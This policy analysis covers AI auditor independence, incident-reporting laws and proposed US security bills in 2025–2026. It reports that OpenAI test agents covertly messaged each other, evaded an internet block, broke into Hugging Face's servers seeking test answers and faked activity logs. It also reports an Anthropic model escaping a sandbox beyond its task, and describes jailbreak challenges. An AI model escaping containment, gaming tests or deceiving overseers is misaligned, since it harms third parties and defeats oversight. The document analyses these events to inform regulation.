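The strongest criticism of METR's role came before its team arrived at Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly says it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre which also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, a power that banks do not have over their regulators.

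The November review is limited evidence that METR can contradict its host, because METR agreed with Anthropic on the main question of whether the risk was low. A harder test would be a finding that should delay a profitable model, particularly if a rival were about to release its own. Social ties may also affect which questions evaluators think to ask, and a right to publish can't correct that.

Replacing METR with complete outsiders would reduce these ties but might produce a worse audit. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that access matters, but so do expertise and repeatable tests. Few people outside the field could have recognised what Anthropic's private figures implied, and people with the expertise to do so are often former colleagues or friends of the people they assess. The defence department's programme for contractors needed thousands of assessors. A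 team of six for each of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks would require only 72 people, but they would have to understand frontier models well enough to challenge the people who build them.

The same few organisations are already working for several companies. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets it compare them but also makes each company worry about its secrets reaching the other. If METR has a blind spot, it will miss the same problem at both. This is partly why Brundage and colleagues want several independent teams for their highest level. Cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's protocols include, can reduce conflicts of interest, but they also leave fewer people available.

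Publishing evaluators' evidence would do more to address capture by the companies they assess than searching for evaluators with no ties at all, because other experts could then check the work. Where secrecy is justified, a second team could examine the evidence withheld from the public and report whether it agrees with the first. Even with both measures, a company could still end an arrangement it found inconvenient, which is one argument for the bills that would make outside audits compulsory.

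## 2025 and 2026: Reporting AI incidents, and the test of summer 2026

An evaluator can work inside an AI company only while the company agrees to it. A legal duty to report incidents applies whether or not the company agrees, but it still depends on somebody at the company recognising that a reportable incident has happened.

### What counts as an AI incident

An "AI incident" is harder to define than a data breach. A company can usually establish whether an intruder has taken data, but "AI incident" may cover a near miss, a theft of model weights, a harmful answer or an agent that acts outside its task.

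KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an event that could count as a near miss. In April 2026 a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a sealed-off computer system and report back. The model did so, then went beyond the request by building a route to the wider internet. Anthropic could call this a successful test or a warning.

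The theft of a model's weights is a definite event, but any harm may come months later or never. Harmful answers can do damage at once, but they are too common to report individually. A developer whose service gives 100 dangerous answers a day would have to file 36,500 reports a year. When an agent deletes the wrong records, the incident may look like an ordinary software bug.

It is also hard to establish whether an AI system caused an incident. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers harm that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to, which could include harm to a patient who followed a chatbot's advice and ignored a doctor's. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticised many of the definition's terms as vague or undefined.

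### What developers have to report

Three laws set the main reporting duties for frontier developers:

| | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same definition as California's |
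| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, possibly more for repeat violations |

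The code allows two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to report to national authorities.

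Reports are largely confidential. California exempts them from its public records law, and officials who pass them on must consider the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity, according to the act's text on the legal site CounselStack. The EU's AI Act also requires officials to protect confidential information. The Commission has published a reporting template for general-purpose models and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

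The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives two main aims for incident reports: early warning and accountability. Each aim suggests a different trigger. If regulators want to hold a company responsible, it makes sense to wait for harm, which is easier to prove than danger. A warning has to come before the harm. The American definition mostly serves accountability, as four examples show:

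| Event | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet during a test but harms nobody | Probably not reportable | Only if the model deceived its developer and the event shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody has yet come to harm | Reportable within five days under the code | Not reportable |
| A chatbot's advice leads to one person's death | Probably reportable within ten days | Probably not, unless the developer had lost control of the model |
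| An agent breaks into another company's servers | Reportable under the code if the breach is serious | Usually not, if nobody is hurt |

The second row is the hardest to justify. The American laws require a report of stolen weights only after the theft has injured or killed someone, but a report is most useful while other developers can still fix the same weakness.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

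In the summer of 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Many copies of the models worked as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

The companies' own accounts, mainly OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), give this sequence:

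| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed or heard |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave each other messages and, by 26 May, get around a block on internet access | An OpenAI team sees some of this around 26 May |
| 27 June | Agents probe OpenAI's research network during the hacking test | A monitoring tool alerts staff, who decide that the test can continue |
| 4–7 July | An internal software service fails after agents have taken control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline, tells its supplier about a vulnerability and resumes testing |
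| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice, without knowing whose model was responsible | The public; Hugging Face has also told law enforcement |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its test with the break-in | OpenAI tells Hugging Face on 20 July |
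| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | The public |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but had to rebuild the compromised machines. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

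OpenAI told the victim, Hugging Face, the same day it understood what had happened, and told the public a day later. But it took much longer to recognise the problem. Hugging Face disclosed the incident first, and OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data.

A duty to report near misses within 15 days might have produced a report by 10 June, a month before the break-in. But such deadlines usually start when the company becomes aware of an incident. One team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognize the significance of those messages. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A reporting law would therefore also have needed a rule about which observations staff must pass on.

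Outsiders have examined only part of this history. OpenAI let the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research study what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to the news site Mission Local. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. The public account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

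Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Meta later disclosed unauthorised access by its own systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. These cases make it unlikely that the Hugging Face break-in was an isolated accident at one company. They don't show how common such incidents are, because developers chose which ones to disclose, and a developer that reports none may not have looked for any.

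### The American laws did not apply

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. California's attorney general is investigating the OpenAI hack.

Nobody died or was physically injured, so the only possible trigger was deception. That part of the definition covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

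Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine each of these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. In July it was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything from OpenAI. The later METR and Redwood investigation found that they had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. The test was meant to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion for tests arguably does not apply. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, saying the law expressly leaves out the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

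The last condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena think a break-in with limited financial damage falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Their main objection is that before a company has to report, it must judge whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has risen, even though officials need reports to help answer those questions.

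They propose requiring reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, even when nobody is harmed. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice first and the details after it has contained the problem. California's emergency office defends the narrower approach, saying the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A low threshold would produce many trivial reports, which is a fair concern, but there are only a few frontier developers, and a report under the state laws needs little more than a date and a summary. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

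### The European inquiries and the research exemption

OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the incident. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) is less sure that the act required a report. The requirement is unclear because the act's definition of a serious incident mentions serious harm to property but not computer break-ins, whereas the voluntary code mentions serious cybersecurity breaches. If the code's five-day reporting period began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the break-in, the deadline was 25 July.

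OpenAI did not formally report another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the site's article, adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could deal with developers only informally until 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests. Both had already volunteered documents, but the office considered these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in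 *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office's requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. A company that refuses such a request or gives misleading answers can be fined for that alone, a lawyer told The Next Web.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

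The companies may have a defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover the incidents. The argument is strongest for OpenAI's research prototype, which did most of the hacking and was never intended for release. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, although the test used a version with fewer safeguards.

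The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which in the act means deliberate trials outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents reached the real world, but the company had meant to keep them inside the laboratory. People familiar with the matter described a more promising argument to Bloomberg, that the incidents are evidence of a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 requires a developer with a powerful model on the market to assess and reduce its risks. The Commission could argue that a company which cannot contain its tests has not done this properly.

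The dispute matters beyond these two cases because, if the exemption covers such tests, a developer must tell the regulator more about a public model with all its safeguards than about a stronger internal model without them. For the same reason, Arnold and Llerena want American law to give governments more visibility into models before release.

### Reporting flaws before they cause incidents

OpenAI reported the vulnerabilities to JFrog, the supplier of the internal software service in which its agents had found them, and one received a CVE number. The ordinary system of coordinated disclosure could handle that part of the incident, but it has no CVE number or patch for the agents' readiness to break into another organization's servers for test answers. OpenAI restricted access to the prototype and promised changes to its training and monitoring.

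Outside researchers who find flaws in a model's behaviour have had less protection than those who find flaws in software. Developers' terms of service often ban the requests that safety tests require, so researchers may lose their accounts for testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who do good-faith safety research. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

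Companies object that they can't tell a researcher from an attacker by their requests. Hugging Face ran into this problem as a defender. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' commands, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, and the staff had to use a Chinese model on their own servers. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers, so that the developer doesn't have to judge intentions from a prompt. This would help established academics more than unknown hobbyists.

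In a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws. The finder would state which version of the system was affected, how to reproduce the behaviour and how often it occurs. Frequency matters because a model may misbehave in only one attempt out of 50. The group also wants developers to accept reports about any kind of flaw, including bias and dangerous advice, not just conventional security holes.

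Some companies already pay for such reports. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past filters that stopped a version of Claude from answering questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, and the company paid out $55,000. That August OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could make GPT-5 answer ten dangerous biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt, but participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

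Secrecy is a bigger problem when a flaw affects several companies. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed strings of text that defeated the safeguards of freely available models, then tried them on commercial ones. The strings worked for about two thirds of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2 percent of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. Someone who reports such a flaw to one developer under a confidentiality agreement can't warn the others. Publishing the flaw exposes the users of the least protected model first.

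Companies also have a stronger case for secrecy here than with ordinary software. Project Zero's 90-day deadline works because the vendor can usually write a patch in that time. If no complete fix exists, publishing the exact prompt used in an attack mainly helps attackers, however long the finder waits. This justifies withholding the prompt, but not withholding the fact that a certain type of attack works on certain models.

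### Who should hold the record

Longpre and colleagues propose a coordination centre that would receive one report and pass it to every affected developer. Several organisations already do part of this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced an agreement in March 2025 under which its members share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Members can speak frankly to each other, but outsiders don't see what they share. The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, are public but rely heavily on news reports, so they could not have recorded the warning signs at OpenAI in May.

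A government agency could require companies to report incidents even when they would rather not. Arnold and Llerena worry that information will go unused in a state office that lacks the expertise to act on it, and they criticise state laws that restrict sharing. They want the national government, and in some cases allies, to receive security-relevant reports. The AI Act already permits the EU to exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed suitable agreements.

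A sensible reporting system would have a confidential file with full technical details for governments and affected developers, and a public list giving each incident's number, date, models involved and consequences. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident suggests that companies can safely publish much more than such a list would contain once they have fixed the vulnerabilities.

Near misses may need to be reported to a body other than the regulator. American pilots report theirs to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and the aviation authority generally doesn't use the reports to punish pilots. The EU's AI Office both receives incident reports and investigates the companies that file them, so a developer unsure whether an event is serious enough to report has a reason not to report it.

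## 2025 and 2026: Designs for binding AI security rules and the proposals before governments

The American reporting laws did not cover the break-ins of summer 2026, and many people now want binding security rules for frontier developers. Researchers at RAND sketched such rules in 2025, and the White House and members of Congress produced their own plans in 2026.

### RAND's four designs

After comparing American security regimes, Mitch and colleagues worked out four designs for AI, ranging from full regulation to voluntary cooperation.

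The strictest design is government-enforced standards. Congress would require developers of high-risk general-purpose models to protect the models from theft, misuse and tampering. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that already tests models with their developers' agreement, would become a regulator with the power to set rules, inspect companies, fine them and suspend their work.

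Authorisation for federal use would extend FedRAMP, the approval scheme for cloud services, to AI developers. A developer that wanted federal customers would hire an accredited assessor, and officials would then grant or refuse an authorisation lasting perhaps two years. A developer that fell short would lose its authorisation. Agencies now reach some models through approved cloud services whose security rules don't fully cover the systems where the developer builds the model, and this design would close that gap.

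The required level of security would depend on the agency's data. A model that handled personnel records would need roughly RAND's SL1 to SL3, and one that handled secret intelligence would need SL5. A model able to help design a weapon could therefore qualify at the lowest level if agencies used it only for personnel work. The highest level would be hard to use, since RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

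Under industry certification, a consortium of developers would write the standards, accredit outside auditors and publish a register of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. It could withdraw a certificate and publicise the reasons. Mitch and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because even industry-run regimes, such as the one for electricity, rely on powers that the government granted.

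The lightest design is self-regulation with government help. Officials would help write standards, share intelligence about attackers, and let companies use the government's penetration testers and staff vetting. Nobody would check whether companies complied or punish those that didn't.

RAND rates the designs as follows:

| Design | Developers covered | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
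|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All that build high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Those that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Those that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Those that cooperate | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements, and the study is inconsistent about the burden of industry certification, which it elsewhere calls moderate. The compliance ratings mostly reflect how far each design can compel a company to take part. RAND advises people who expect frontier AI to threaten catastrophe to favour the government-led designs, and says those who see less risk can reasonably choose a lighter one.

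Voluntary certification has a discouraging history. TRUSTe's seal attracted untrustworthy websites, although that danger is smaller for AI, where customers can judge the few famous developers individually. The greater danger is that the consortium's standards will be too lenient, because developers who find them too strict can leave.

### One developer under government-enforced standards

Suppose a developer with revenue of $5 billion a year trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Under RAND's strictest design, the process would go roughly like this:

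1. The developer registers the model, stating how much computing power the training took and where that power came from.
2. The regulator puts the developer in the highest of three tiers, which covers models above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.
3. The developer looks for weaknesses in its systems, staff and suppliers, and writes a security plan. The plan must include a fixed list of controls, roughly those of SL3. It must also achieve certain outcomes by whatever means the developer chooses, such as preventing a foreign state's hackers from stealing the weights.
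4. The regulator reviews the plan. Its inspectors then visit, interview engineers and executives, and compare the plan with what staff actually do.
5. Testers from the NSA or CISA try to break in.

From then on the developer has to report serious incidents within 72 hours and summarise smaller ones every quarter. Employees can report violations confidentially.

If the inspectors found that 120 people could reach the weights although the plan allows only 100, the regulator would first order the developer to correct this. The deadline might be 30 days if the regulator considered the problem critical or 90 if moderate, and it would check progress every month. A developer that repeatedly failed to apply such a basic control could be fined between $500,000 and $10 million. For systemic failures or wilful negligence, fines would start at $10 million and grow by, for example, $5 million a day.

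RAND also suggests capping the total penalty, for instance at 2 percent of yearly revenue. This developer would reach its cap of $100 million after 18 days and would pay nothing more for further delay. A company with revenue of $500 million would reach its cap with the initial $10 million penalty. The power to suspend training or release is therefore the more serious threat to a company that refuses to comply.

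The design combines the site-specific plans of the chemical regime with fixed rules for basic controls. So few companies train models in the top tier that the regulator would avoid the health department's shortage of inspectors there. The lowest tier is more doubtful because it covers every model below 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, and so could oblige thousands of small developers to register and certify their own compliance. Defence contractors' self-assessments were unreliable, and checking those of small developers would distract the regulator from the companies that matter most.

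### Voluntary reviews at the White House

The Trump administration chose something close to RAND's lightest design, at least on paper. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Companies that saw Anthropic forced to withdraw two models are unlikely to treat the next official request as optional.

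The main advantage of this approach is speed. The government restricted two models within weeks of the order, whereas Congress has not yet passed any of the bills described below. The main drawback is secrecy. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still withholding information on the framework in early November. The Orange Book's criteria were public, although companies and evaluators argued for years about what they meant. If the criteria are secret, developers can't prepare for a test, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

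President Trump has given mixed signals about going further. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Even so, the White House has begun to press for audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that its AI task force, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Developers then had less than four weeks left, so they will probably turn to the few evaluators they already know.

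### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In exchange, it would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats opposed it at once. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

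The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) corrected one fault in the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft did not require actual harm before an event counted as a critical safety incident. But its definition was too broad, because it included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that covers every time a user gets past a filter, which might happen thousands of times a day on a popular chatbot.

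On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It had three sponsors from each party, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill dropped the draft's sections on subjects such as workers and research. It also limited the override of state law to three functions, as the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains.

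The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, sorts developers by size, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in this table:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly outside audit |
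| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed organisation for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The licensed organisation, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. This second check corrects the main weakness of California's law, under which a company can comply by following a weak framework. The assessment also covers models that a company uses only internally.

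The bill uses an unusual definition of "good enough" safeguards, which must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, if a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and the worst plausible disaster would cost $1 trillion, the model passes only if the chance of that disaster is below 2 percent. There is no settled way to tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent one, and many people would reject a 1 percent chance of such a disaster whatever the benefits.

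The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including severe-risk tests and outside audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. The FRONTIER Act deals with this partly by making each would-be verifier propose its own methods, which the Commerce Department must approve before issuing a licence. That gives the methods room to develop, but it also lets AI developers choose the verifier with the most convenient ones, much as manufacturers shopped for laboratories under the Common Criteria.

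### Reports and penalties in the FRONTIER Act

The bill requires developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is harmed. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. They have 72 hours to report an incident after learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has occurred.

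That wording could have mattered in the summer of 2026. A regulator could argue that OpenAI already had sufficient facts in late May, when one of its teams saw agents getting around a block on internet access. OpenAI could reply that the agents had not yet escaped its control, a phrase the bill does not define.

The fines are also much heavier than those in the states. The maximum is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a new violation. A company that barely qualified as very large would average about $1.7 billion a year in revenue, and a year-long violation could cost it more than a fifth of that.

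The act could weaken over time because the Commerce Department can raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the act, and Congress would have to amend it to cover them.

### Who may stop a dangerous model

The July bill also lets the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully risks up to ten years in prison.

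The developer can demand a hearing at which the secretary has to justify the order. But courts can't lift a provisional order before a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds.

This would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of such a risk. If the law had been in force in June and officials had acted against Anthropic on those grounds, they would have had to state their reasons and offer a hearing, but they could also have kept the models off the market for longer than 19 days.

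Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only after convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The model would presumably stay available while the court decided, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would be unavailable while the developer appealed. Anthropic's draft would protect the public less well if the danger were real, but it would better protect companies against a mistaken or politically motivated order. Anthropic has had an obvious interest in that protection since June.

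Anthropic's draft would also let evaluators work without a licence and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Duty of care and liability

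In September three senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a more general obligation on developers, a duty of care. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The duty would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

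The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This standard is purely outcome-based, and developers would depend on official guidance even more than chemical plants did.

The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the November election.

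Democrats then proposed separate plans. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a framework for catastrophic risks from the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat and a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Easier lawsuits would address the externality directly, without an inspector. But lawsuits come after the harm, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any developer can pay.

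### Three stronger bills in December

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three more demanding proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, a draft SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats and a Republican, and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

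They compare with the earlier FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft as follows:

| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who checks the developer | What the government can do about a dangerous model | Effect on stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers, within minimum requirements from the Commerce Department | Private auditors hired by the developer; licensed ones for the largest companies | Suspend it by emergency order | Overrides them on transparency, audits and incident reports |
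| Senate draft | Congress, through a general duty of care | Unsettled | Block its release, subject to a court challenge | Overrides them |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Nobody; it has no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Block it | Keeps them |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | Block its release or order a halt | Keeps them |
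| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval it needs for release | Keeps them |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest proposal. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain degree of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

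None of these proposals is law. The July bill had gone to committee, and Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revision, although the two were still talking. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will control the new Congress, which may help the stricter versions.

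### The quarrel over state laws

The most consistent dispute has been over the states' role. The July FRONTIER Act aimed to displace the laws of California and New York and a similar law in Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. State attorneys general could ask to receive developers' reports and could sue under the federal law.

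The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a single standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Breach notification laws support this argument because they vary from state to state. Their history also supports letting states act, because a federal law that blocked new state laws in 2002 might have prevented California from passing the first breach notification law.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its compulsory audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had never before supported a federal requirement of this kind. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification organisations, also welcomed the bill. It takes no money from frontier developers, but it has an interest in seeing its idea adopted.

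In a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), twenty safety and consumer groups called for binding government safety standards, independent audits of models before both internal and public use, and freedom for states to go further. They argued that the summer's incidents had shown the limits of voluntary transparency. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, also signed the letter.

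All three December proposals meet the demand to keep state laws, and the SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the other demands. But keeping state laws means a developer may have to describe one incident to several authorities under different definitions, as utilities and banks already do. Congress could reduce this duplication by letting one report satisfy both federal and state law, while still allowing states to set stricter rules.

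### Old problems in the new bills

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own auditor, the same arrangement that weakened the Common Criteria and SOC 2. But neither the yearly auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. A licensed verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see it. The verifier must also disclose any limits on its access.

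A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved prove unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Britain could also withdraw licences from careless laboratories, but it never did. Withdrawing a licence would be even harder for the American government if there were only two or three verifiers and the largest developers needed them to comply with the law. The bill partly allows for this by requiring a yearly report to Congress on the number of verifiers and their independence.

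The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would assess a model if one mistake could cost them a billion dollars. But a careless verifier would bear almost none of the loss, so the fear of losing its licence has to keep it careful, whereas an insurer is careful because its own money is at risk.

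Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would avoid the conflict of interest over fees. But they would need expertise that Mitch and colleagues fear the government lacks, and developers can pay experts far higher salaries than the government can.

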